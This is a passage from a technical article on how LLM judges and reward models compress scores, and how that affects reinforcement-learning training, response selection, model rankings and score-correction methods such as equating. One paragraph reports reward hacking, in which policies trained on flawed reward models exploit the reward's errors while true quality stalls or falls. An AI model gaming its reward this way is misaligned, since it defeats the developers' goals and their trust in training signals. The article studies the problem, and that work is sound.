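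The researchers tried Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, and it gave the top score to 573 of 600 plans. If the lower scores fell at random, every plan in a group of eight would get the top score 69% of the time. The system trained with this judge solved 51.5% of problems across four coding benchmarks, compared with 52.3% when the reward depended only on correct answers. The system solved 54.9% when trained with a reward model that Han and colleagues had trained to tell good plans from flawed ones. As the analysis predicts, training with the near-constant judge worked about as well as training with no judge.

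### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied rewards that differ only slightly. For a given prompt, they define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the responses the policy might write, weighted by how likely it is to write them. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

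(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Compressing the rewards to a tenth of their original spread divides the variance by 100, which multiplies this minimum time by about 4.6. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly afterwards either.

The formula does not include accuracy, which Razin and colleagues define as the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Training can therefore be very slow with a perfectly accurate reward model that gives all likely responses nearly the same reward, and faster with a mostly inaccurate one that gives a much higher reward to one good response.

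Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using RLOO. This method compares each reward with the average of the others in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A separate reward model supplied the "true" reward. They trained five reward models to imitate it, and made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They put all the reward models on the same overall scale, which would have undone a uniform linear compression, so the sixth model's low variance wasn't just the result of using different units.

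One of the six reward models had perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11. It raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate models, which had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and were only 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own responses. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at .83 with reward variance, −.28 with accuracy on those responses, and .94 with an average of variance and a broader measure of accuracy. The negative correlation is not a general rule, because it comes from only six models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate but slow.

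The theory applies less directly to GRPO. *MMR1* (2025) argues that a similar link between variance and progress holds for GRPO after adjusting some constants, but those constants have to account for the division by the standard deviation. Compressing scores linearly still leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that when every reward is either 1 or −1, GRPO's gradient is at most proportional to the group's standard deviation, which then depends on how evenly the group splits between the two rewards. In a group of eight, the sizes of the advantages add up to 8 for an even split and 5.3 for a split of seven to one. These totals would be the same if the two rewards were 0.50 and 0.51. A ceiling can therefore weaken GRPO's updates by putting nearly all responses in the top category, even if they differ in quality.

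A later experiment with GRPO fits this account. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used probes as judges. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and these probes estimated the probability that a response meets a criterion. For probes on four sizes of model, the table shows how well each one matched GPT-4o's verdicts on a fixed set of responses and how well a policy scored after being trained with it. The policy scored 0.232 before training.

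| Size of the probed model | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1, maximum 1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The most accurate probe trained the worst policy. As a possible explanation, Xie and colleagues point to their finding that larger probes gave more saturated rewards (closer to the end of the scale), which reduced the variation within groups. Probabilities rarely tie exactly, and GRPO enlarges the remaining differences, so the harm may have come from noise in them. The experiment covers only one family of policies and one training set-up.

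*EditScore* (2025) reports a similar result for image editing, though the evidence is weaker. It compares a reward model trained on labels from GPT-4.1 with one trained on labels from GPT-5, which were more accurate but less spread out. The GPT-4.1 reward model produced a slightly better policy, with scores of 6.375 against 6.292 on one evaluation and 5.834 against 5.768 on another. But the two reward models were almost equally accurate (0.637 and 0.638), so the comparison can't show that variance makes up for a large loss of accuracy.

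### When finer scores make training worse

GRPO also amplifies meaningless differences in reward. If seven responses in a group get the same reward and the eighth gets a lower one, the advantages are always 0.38 and −2.65, however small the gap. Suppose eight responses are equally good but the judge gives seven of them 0.80 and one 0.79. Training then pushes against the last response as hard as if it had scored 0. A coarser scale would correctly have given all eight the same score. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) calls for rewards that vary whenever responses differ in quality, but keeping rewards equal when quality is equal is just as important.

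Even a very consistent judge can create such false differences. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which a judge evaluated ten solutions ten times each, and its repeated verdicts on rubric criteria agreed 98.3% of the time. If the disagreements were spread evenly, each verdict would have about a 0.9% chance of differing from the judge's usual one. Scoring eight identical responses on seven criteria each takes 56 verdicts, so the chance that at least one would differ is 38%. The real figure is probably lower for most groups, because disagreements tend to concentrate on a few borderline criteria.

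Some methods try to reduce this noise. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) proposes smoothing rewards across responses that have similar internal representations, which deliberately lowers the spread within each group. In the paper's tests of a simpler kind of smoothing, raising the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the trained model's scores, so more smoothing does not always help. *Judging the Judges* (October 2026, unrelated to the essay study of that name) gets finer rewards by averaging the possible ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. It uses two judges and leaves out responses on which their average ratings differ too much.

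Random errors partly cancel out over many prompts, but systematic errors add up. If a judge tends to give a 9 to long answers and an 8 to equally good short ones, training will make answers longer, whereas true/false verdicts might have hidden the preference. Razin and colleagues tested four publicly available reward models. The one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gains in the true reward. In their longer runs with other reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on it directly, and sometimes fell. This is reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit errors in its reward.

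Han and colleagues found that a score can reliably distinguish good reasoning from bad and still fail to help as a reward. On held-out maths problems, their trained reward model scored the original reasoning above a deliberately flawed version 99% of the time. But when they added its score to the reward for coding without multiplying by uplift, the system solved 51.6% of the benchmark problems, slightly fewer than with no quality score, which suggests that plans that looked good did not always help the model that had to follow them.

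Finer rewards can slow training even when they are completely accurate. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses if these earn a decent reward and are much more common than excellent ones. Suppose a prompt has two requirements. In a group of eight responses, one meets both, four meet only the easier one and three meet neither. The table shows the GRPO advantages under a reward that gives half credit for each requirement and under one that gives credit only for meeting both.

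| Reward | Meets both | Meets one | Meets neither | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit for each | 1.89 | 0.38 | −1.13 | 32% |
| Credit only for both | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 75% |

With half credit, training encourages the four half-right responses as well as the fully correct one. The all-or-nothing reward discourages the half-right responses, although it produces far more ties.

Shang and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, the model could end up learning only the easier one with half credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked well. However, the model learns nothing from the all-or-nothing reward when no response in a group meets both requirements, because all the responses then get the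 same score. In some of the experiments where one requirement was easier, the model quickly learned both with half credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

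## Compressed scores in choosing responses and models

GRPO can spread out a narrow set of scores, but people usually use unadjusted scores when choosing which response to show a user, which model to deploy or which judge to use. Compression affects each choice differently. When two responses to one prompt tie for the top score, the system has to pick one at random, but averaging scores over many prompts can reveal a small difference between models.

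### Picking the best response to one prompt

Linear compression doesn't harm best-of-n selection, because the highest-scoring response stays the highest. Less regular changes in scores can also largely preserve the order. When Son and colleagues reworded the judging prompt for the two GPT-OSS judges, the scores shifted, but the old and new rankings of the mathematics solutions had a rank correlation above .9.

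Ties make response selection worse. Landesberg gives the example of four responses with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks one at random, and the average quality of its pick is 0.74.

Landesberg's main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models. Each prompt had four responses, three from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and one from a larger Llama. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and the dataset supplied a reference score. The main measure was recovery, which is 0% if the judge picks responses no better than chance and 100% if it always picks the best one.

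GPT-5 had a recovery of 21.0%. It picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from random picking. Yet its scores correlated at .47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable.

Most of that correlation comes from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and the judge and the reference both score those answers low. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was .27. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributes 0.06 to the overall .47, so a judge whose scores were uncorrelated with the reference within prompts could still reach an overall correlation of .41.

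Within prompts, the slope of the judge's scores on the reference scores was 0.18 and the correlation was .27, which implies that the judge's scores varied about two thirds as much as the reference scores. This narrower spread explains only part of the low slope, which would have been 0.67 if the scores had been perfectly correlated.

The judge gave the same score to 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied only 16.1%. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score. GPT-5's tendency to give all the responses to a prompt the same score contributed more to these ties than its use of only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. If it had used those 20 scores equally often and independently of the prompt, only 5% of pairs would have tied.

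Landesberg also forced the scores into 20 levels to test whether coarse scoring was the cause. On 3,741 prompts, recovery stayed at 20.7% and the tie rate rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. Landesberg concludes that coarseness does not fully explain the results. However, the judge was already using about 20 scores, so this change could hardly have made a difference. Getting finer scores from the judge would be a better test.

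### Do ties hide real preferences?

A judge that gives two responses the same score may still be able to tell which is better. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by showing GPT-5 both responses at once and asking it to choose. The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. GPT-5 had tied 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it saw these responses side by side, it nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

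The advantage did not carry over to a stricter test with four responses per prompt, in which the judge compared all six possible pairs.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with all pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing all the pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery of 79.8% with separate scores is so far above the 21.0% in the main experiment that the 40 prompts may be unusual. In a larger test on the 3,741 prompts, however, ranking the four responses by the available pairwise results raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, though hardly any prompts had all six comparisons. Pairwise judging therefore looks useful for choosing between two responses, but the evidence for using it to choose among four is mixed.

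Averaging repeated scores also breaks ties. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each response, which cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29% but raised the share of correct picks only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence for 12 open-weight judges. The judges scored two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, one that GPT-4 preferred and one that it didn't. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the preferred response higher, and lenient agreement also counts ties as correct. Their difference is therefore the tie rate, and their average is the judge's expected accuracy if a coin flip settled each tie.

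| Judge | Scale | Strict agreement | Lenient agreement | Tie rate | Accuracy with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 92.6% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 88.3% | 27% | 75% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69% | 51% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 68.1% | 34% | 51% |
| Average of 12 judges | 1 to 5 | 33.8% | 87.0% | 53% | 60% |
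| Average of 12 judges | 1 to 10 | 43.2% | 78.8% | 36% | 61% |

Doubling the number of levels removed a third of the ties but improved average accuracy by less than one percentage point. InternLM's tie rate halved, but its accuracy stayed near chance because it resolved the broken ties incorrectly about as often as correctly. The longer scale did add some useful information to Llama 70B's scores. These judges are old, and GPT-4's preferences are an imperfect standard, but the results show that a lower tie rate alone is a poor reason to prefer a scale.

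Accuracy figures can also hide ties. As Girrbach and colleagues point out, a judge that gets 40% of pairs right and 10% wrong, and ties the other half, has an accuracy of 65% if coin flips break the ties.

### How many prompts a comparison of two models needs

Averaging helps more in deciding which of two models is better overall. Suppose both models answer the same n prompts, and one is better by D points of true quality on average. If the judge's slope is b, its scores for the two models differ by bD on average. If the score difference has a standard deviation of s across prompts, the average difference has a standard error of s/√n.

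A conventional test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the expected difference has to be larger, at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting bD equal to 2.80 × s/√n and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × s² / (bD)²

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to plan a test of how often safety judges change their verdicts. Detecting a rise in that rate from 5% to 10% takes about 185 cases.

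The next table gives the number of prompts needed to detect a true gap of 0.2 points.

| Slope | Noise (s) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 785 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 196 |

Halving the slope quadruples the number of prompts needed if the noise stays the same, but has no effect if the noise also halves. Real judges probably fall in between, because the noise has two sources. The true gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt, and compression shrinks that variation along with the average gap. The judge also makes random errors, which compression may not shrink. If each source supplies half the variance at a slope of 1, halving the slope raises the number of prompts needed from 196 to 491.

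A ceiling also reduces noise, because when a judge gives mostly 5s, its scores vary little. In the earlier Rasch example, the gap between works at 0 and 1 logits was 0.71 points for the neutral judge and 0.19 for the lenient one. If both judges' scores were equally noisy, detecting the smaller gap would take 14 times as many prompts. Because the lenient judge's scores vary less, it would need only about four times as many if one model always wrote at 0 logits and the other at 1, or about 87 prompts compared with the neutral judge's 22.

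Pairwise comparisons need large samples too. In *The Resolution Blind Spot*, Zhang and Fan (2026) calculate how many prompts are needed when a judge sees each pair in both orders and ties and contradictory verdicts are dropped. If 20% of prompts drop out, it takes 249 prompts to detect that one model is better when it wins 60% of the remaining comparisons, 983 when it wins 55%, and 6,159 when it wins 52%. The share that drops out also tends to grow as models become more alike, because the order of the responses then has more influence on the verdict.

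Zhang and Fan's own project compared old and new versions of a computer-science tutor on only 144 prompts. The judge preferred each version on 61 of them, so the team kept the old one. The new version later proved more accurate on 1,359 multiple-choice questions, at 70.8% against 67.9%. Zhang and Fan blame the judge's low resolution, and with 144 prompts it had only a 16% chance of detecting a 55% win rate. But the judge was comparing free-form explanations, and the two versions may have been equally good at those. If so, a larger sample would only have confirmed the tie, and the team would still have needed the multiple-choice test to find the difference in accuracy.

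### How a ceiling can hide or reverse a ranking

Testing on more prompts cannot correct a ranking that the judge gets wrong on average. If the judge compresses every score by the same linear rule, the better model still has the higher mean. With a ceiling on scores, the better model may have the lower mean, because the ceiling lowers the mean more for a model whose best answers are excellent.

The table shows how the earlier judge, which adds two points to each quality level and caps the result at 5, scores three invented models. Each model gives two kinds of answers equally often.

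| Model | Quality of answers | Mean quality | Judge's scores | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 and 3 | 3.0 | 5 and 5 | 5.0 |
| Uneven | 2 and 5 | 3.5 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| Strong | 3 and 5 | 4.0 | 5 and 5 | 5.0 |

The ceiling hides the difference between the steady and strong models, and it reverses the order of the steady and uneven ones. Using 10,000 prompts instead of 100 would only make the wrong order look more certain. A harsh judge favours uneven models instead. If it subtracts two points and never scores below 1, a model that always writes at quality 3 averages 1.0, while a worse model that alternates between 1 and 4 averages 1.5.

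No one can detect the problem from the scores alone. The steady and uneven models' scores could also come from an accurate judge rating two different models, one that always writes at quality 5 and one that alternates between 4 and 5, and the ranking would then be correct. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that this ambiguity can arise on any scale with three or more levels, even with unlimited data, unless there are correct scores or other prior knowledge to check against.

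A pass/fail scale preserves the ranking of models under milder conditions than a longer scale does. The judge must make the same kinds of errors on every model and pass good answers more often than bad ones. A model with more good answers then gets more passes, although pass/fail scoring ignores how good each good answer is. On longer scales, a large difference between models can also be enough to establish their ranking, because no plausible pattern of judging errors would reverse it.

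### Compression on real leaderboards

In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) encountered ceiling effects when choosing a model to write summaries at the software company ServiceNow. On 445 contracts, eight models' average scores for avoiding hallucinations differed by at most 0.00225 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing one contract's score from 1 to 0 would move an average by that much, so these scores give almost no basis for a choice.

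They also report narrow ranges on public data, but the conclusion is less clear there. On 6,440 scientific papers, five models' average scores ran from 9.01 to 9.42 out of 10. Even if the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of one point across papers, a gap of 0.41 would be 33 times its standard error. The judge therefore separates the top and bottom models easily, though its ranking may still be wrong.

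Fahimi and colleagues proposed finer measures, such as how many of a contract's main facts a summary keeps without adding minor ones. These spread the models over 0.32 to 0.48 points and put GPT-4.1-mini ahead of larger models. But no human preference data confirms that the higher-scoring models write better summaries.

Sometimes the texts being rated explain the narrow range of scores. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found compressed scores when judges rated reference translations and summaries, which are meant to be good. When the same judges rated real system outputs, every judge's scores had a lower average and a higher standard deviation.

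A larger study suggests that judges can rank systems well even when they give many tied scores. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 judges score responses from 63 systems to 500 instructions, and compared the resulting rankings with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Depending on the prompt, the language models gave a score from 0 to 100, a label from "very bad" to "very good", or a comparison with a fixed model's response. The scores and labels produced many ties, yet they generally ranked systems better than the comparisons did. The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B with labels, reached a Kendall's τ of .83.

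One reason may be that compression affects a win rate less than a mean. A win rate counts how often one system outscores another, leaving out ties. When the lenient judge in the Rasch example didn't tie the two works, it scored the better one higher 74% of the time, close to the neutral judge's 79%. But about two thirds of the lenient judge's comparisons are ties, so only about a third count toward the win rate.

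Gera and colleagues found the opposite of compression in win rates. When people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This gap may arise because human voters disagree with each other, which pulls their win rates toward 50%, and not because the judge's win rates are exaggerated. Exaggerated win rates can also be useful, since a developer needs fewer prompts to see which system is ahead.

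Bias for or against particular systems is more damaging. GPT-4-0613 ranked 27th among humans but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, found that LLM judges placed every ranker built on a language model above a set of "oracle" rankings, the reverse of the human order. Both results could occur without a compressed scale.

Bias can far outweigh noise in recent pairwise judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges compared nine systems on 4,000 prompts that had human votes. Kendall's τ with the human ranking was .89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, .67 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and .17 for GPT-6 Luna.

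For 23 pairs of systems where voters preferred one system at least 60% of the time, Han and Kim drew repeated samples to see how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce that preference reliably. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 on 22 of the pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more on eight. Luna failed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 16 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100. It reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and agreed with the voters on only seven, so collecting more verdicts would make some of its disagreements look more certain. The study measures agreement with voters' tastes, so it does not show that Haiku judges quality better than Opus.

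### Picking a judge

A judge that is good at one of these tasks may be mediocre at another. Gera and colleagues found that judges with better results on RewardBench, which tests choices between individual responses, were not always better at ranking systems. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked judges by their chance-corrected agreement on three benchmarks, and some judges ranked higher on one benchmark than on another.

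For best-of-n selection, correlation within prompts matters more than overall correlation. Landesberg compared five more judges on 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .87 | .70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .59 | .42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .56 | .47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .47 | .27 | 23.8% |
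| Llama 3.3 70B | .31 | .23 | 18.6% |

Either correlation would have led to the right choice, GPT-5.2. The two correlations rank Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini differently, and the overall correlation happens to match recovery better for that pair. The within-prompt correlation is still the safer guide, because the overall correlation depends heavily on which prompts and responses the test includes. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt in the main experiment, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from .47 to .82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at distinguishing the other four responses.

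Severity could also affect which judge looks best on QWK. In the first ten-essay example, the central rater has a QWK of 0.76 and the lenient rater 0.68. Shifting both raters' scores to match the accurate rater's mean raises the central rater's QWK to 0.80 and the lenient rater's to 1.00.

Sunkavalli tested whether this happens with real judges. Sunkavalli first used a random half of the Portuguese essays to estimate how far each of the 12 judges' scores were from the human scores on each sub-score, then subtracted those differences from the judges' scores on the other half, rounded the results to permitted scores, and compared the QWK rankings before and after this correction.

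Adjusting for severity changed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was only .029 in QWK. With so many pairs, some reversals could arise by chance, so Sunkavalli repeated the analysis with the severity corrections shuffled among the judges. A reversal had to exceed .107 to stand out from the shuffled results, and none came close. The study therefore did not show that adjusting for severity reorders judges.

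However, this test could not have detected a modest effect. Only reversals larger than about .11 would have counted, and all 12 judges had QWK values between .18 and .38. On the half of the essays used for the ranking, the top five judges were between .336 and .367, so severity could have determined which of them came first without the test detecting it.

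## Correcting compressed scores

A developer can correct compressed scores after the judge has given them, or change how the judge produces them. Correcting scores afterward takes little work, but the correction can use only the information in the scores. Changing how the judge scores can reveal differences that a single whole number hides, though it often requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

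### What rescaling can recover

As the earlier examples showed, rescaling can restore score differences that a judge has halved, but it can't separate pieces of work that the judge gave the same score. It can also undo nonlinear compression if better work still gets a higher score and the developer can work out the rule that maps the original scores to the compressed ones.

Rescaling also stretches the judge's random errors. The hedging judge in the earlier example had a slope of 0.5 and the smallest squared error possible given its noisy impressions. The table shows the effect of stretching its scores around their mean.

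| Stretch | Slope on true quality | SD of scores | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Until the SD matches that of true quality | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Until the slope is 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Both stretches make individual scores less accurate, but the full stretch is still the right choice for averages over many answers. It restores the one-point gap between the two models that the judge scored half a point apart. The comparison still needs as many prompts as before, because the noise doubles along with the gap. Stretching doesn't affect best-of-n selection, because it keeps the responses in the same order.

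### Three ways to equate scores

Equating converts one rater's scores to another's scale. For an LLM judge, the usual starting point is a set of anchor essays that both people and the judge have scored. The simplest method, a mean shift, adds a constant to every score so that the judge's mean matches the human mean. Linear equating also matches the standard deviation:

new score = reference mean + (SD(reference) / SD(judge)) × (score − judge mean)

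Equipercentile equating replaces each score with the reference score that has the same percentile rank. Here are all three applied to the central rater from the first table of ten essays, with the accurate rater as the reference:

| Essays | Accurate | Central | Mean shift | Linear | Equipercentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| C, D, E | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| F, G, H | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 3 | 3 |
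| I, J | 4 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 4 | 4 |

The mean shift subtracts 0.25 from every score. This lowers the mean squared error only from 0.33 to 0.26 and introduces errors in the scores of essays F to H, which were correct. Linear equating doubles each score's distance from 2.75 and moves the centre to 2.5, which recovers every correct score. Equipercentile equating does too. For example, 20% of the central rater's scores are 2 or lower and 20% of the accurate rater's are 1 or lower, so a 2 becomes a 1.

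If the central rater had to round to whole numbers, essays C to H would tie, and neither linear nor equipercentile equating could recover the scores. Linear equating would give all six a 2.5 and equipercentile equating would give all six a 3, although three deserve a 2 and three deserve a 3.

Linear and equipercentile equating compare only the overall distributions of judge and human scores, not the two scores for each essay. If a judge scored essays at random, equipercentile equating would make its score distribution match the human one, but its scores would still be unrelated to the quality of the essays.

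Linear equating matches the spread of a judge's scores to the spread of human scores, which includes the human raters' errors. If human scores have a reliability of 0.6, their standard deviation is 1.29 times that of true quality, so linear equating would stretch a perfect judge's scores by 29%. More anchor essays wouldn't help, because the extra spread comes from errors in the human scores, not from the size of the sample.

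Least-squares regression of the human scores on the judge's scores avoids this problem, since random errors in the human scores don't bias the fitted line. But regression multiplies the judge's deviations from its mean score by r × SD(human) / SD(judge), where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. When the correlation is low, the corrected scores end up much closer together than the human scores, because compressing them helps minimize squared error.

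### Held-out errors and pass marks

Sunkavalli tested equating on the Portuguese ENEM essays by drawing 100 anchor essays, fitting each correction to them and applying it to 400 other essays, and repeated this 200 times. The error in the table is the root mean squared error in points on the 0-to-1,000 scale, averaged over the 12 judges. The last two columns give shares of all essays for Amazon's Nova Lite at a pass mark of 600. A false fail is an essay that passed on the human score but failed on the judge's.

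| Correction | Error | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean shift | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Most of the improvement comes from removing severity. The difference between the mean shift and linear equating is too small to be reliable with 100 anchors. Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for equipercentile equating to overfitting, meaning that the correction fitted chance features of the anchor sample.

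A simpler explanation is that the linear correction worked like a regression, while equipercentile equating restored the full human spread. Sunkavalli's figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' correlations with them averaged .515. Regression should then leave an error of 180 × √(1 − .515²), or 154 points, and any method that restores the full spread should leave about 180 × √(2 × (1 − .515)), or 177 points. These are almost exactly the errors reported for linear and equipercentile equating, respectively. So the linear correction seems to have left its scores with only about half the human spread, and the equipercentile error is roughly what we should expect from restoring that spread with judges this inaccurate. Giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of 180 points.

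The pass-mark results support this reading. Equipercentile equating misclassified 28% of essays, slightly more than the 26% for the other two corrections, but its false passes and false fails balanced, so about the right number of students passed. The mean shift passed too many. A school that cares about its overall pass rate might prefer equipercentile equating, though the balance doesn't help students who are wrongly failed. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the panel is fit to make pass-fail decisions alone, even after correction.

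Anchoring works better for keeping averages comparable over time. Equating Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 essays reduced the false 133-point decline between them to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of trials. Ten anchors correct the level of individual scores almost as well as 100. The error after a mean shift was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

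In a larger comparison, *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 corrections for four judges on five datasets, all with five-point scales. A version of equipercentile equating that updates after each new human label ranked first overall. It cut the median absolute error from about 0.77 to 0.53 points and raised exact agreement with the human score from about 42% to 55%.

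This doesn't really contradict Sunkavalli. One of the three measures behind the ranking was the distance between the judge's and the human distribution, which equipercentile equating minimizes by design. The other two give less weight to large errors than squared error does. A five-point scale also has only five scores to convert, so a small anchor set provides more data for each. Subasic and colleagues warn that a correction can reach a low average error by pulling every score toward the mean, which is why they also report the distributions.

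None of the 17 corrections made the judges better at ranking responses. The median rank correlation with human scores was .494 before and after. The corrections also did poorly on BiGGen Bench, a dataset in which every question has its own rubric, probably because the right conversion differs between rubrics.

How flexible the correction should be depends on how many human labels there are. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends matching the mean and standard deviation on an anchor set for each new judge. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* simulates a judge whose scores follow a curve. With 100 anchors, a linear correction reproduced the human distribution about twice as well as a flexible one. With 1,500 labels, the flexible correction did better on every measure, because a straight line cannot fit a curve however much data there is.

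Using more than one score per essay also helps the correction. The system in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) first combines a judge's scores on several traits in a regression and then maps the result onto the human distribution. Two essays with the same overall score may differ on the traits, so the regression can separate them, which no conversion of the overall score alone could do.

### Fair averages

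The many-facet Rasch model corrects for judges' severity when it estimates quality. Its estimates are in logits, which mean little to a student, so analysts often convert them into fair averages. A work's fair average is the score the model predicts it would get from a judge of average severity on a criterion of average difficulty.

In the earlier Rasch example, fair averages turn the lenient judge's 4.68 and 4.87 back into 3.00 and 3.71, the neutral judge's expected scores. But the correction magnifies errors near the top of the scale. If the lenient judge's average is off by 0.05 points because it comes from a limited number of ratings, the fair average is off by about 0.2. A work that gets only 5s has no finite quality estimate.

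A fair average that corrects only for severity doesn't remove central tendency. The central judge from the earlier example has a severity of 0 and averages 3.74 on a work with a quality of 2 logits. If the analyst assumes the neutral judge's thresholds, the model estimates the quality at about 1 logit, and the fair average leaves the score at 3.74. If the analyst uses the central judge's own thresholds, the model recovers the quality of 2 logits, which the neutral judge's thresholds then convert to a fair average of 4.30. The neutral thresholds have to come from outside the panel, for example from trusted human ratings.

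### Correcting the human labels

All these corrections move the judge's scores toward the human scores, including any errors in them. If the people who scored the anchor essays were harsh, equating makes the judge harsh too. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) therefore applies a many-facet Rasch model to human raters, with separate thresholds for each rater.

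The data were 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries produced by 19 sources, mostly language models. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Most raters gave many 7s, and agreement among the raters was modest, with a QWK between .31 and .50. One rater, R10, was severe and had widely spaced thresholds, a sign of central tendency.

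T5 had the highest raw average score among the language models, but after correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that harsh raters, including R10, had scored the new top-ranked model.

The corrected ranking is less secure than it looks. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so the sources should have faced a similar mix of harsh and lenient raters. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint one. Separate Rasch analyses can have different zero points, which may explain some of the changes in rank. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept, and it supports the claim that trained raters differ in severity and centrality better than it supports the corrected ranking.

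### Bridge: a model that links human and judge scores

Equating assumes that a given judge score always needs the same correction. That fails if a judge overrates, say, long answers. The model called Bridge, which Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, allows for such features. It assumes that people and the judge each have an underlying, unrounded score for every response, and links the two:

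judge's underlying score = β × human underlying score + γ × features

β is a slope, the features might include length or tone, and γ measures how much each feature shifts the judge's score. People and the judge have separate cut-offs for turning an underlying score into a category, so the model can also represent a judge that avoids the top category.

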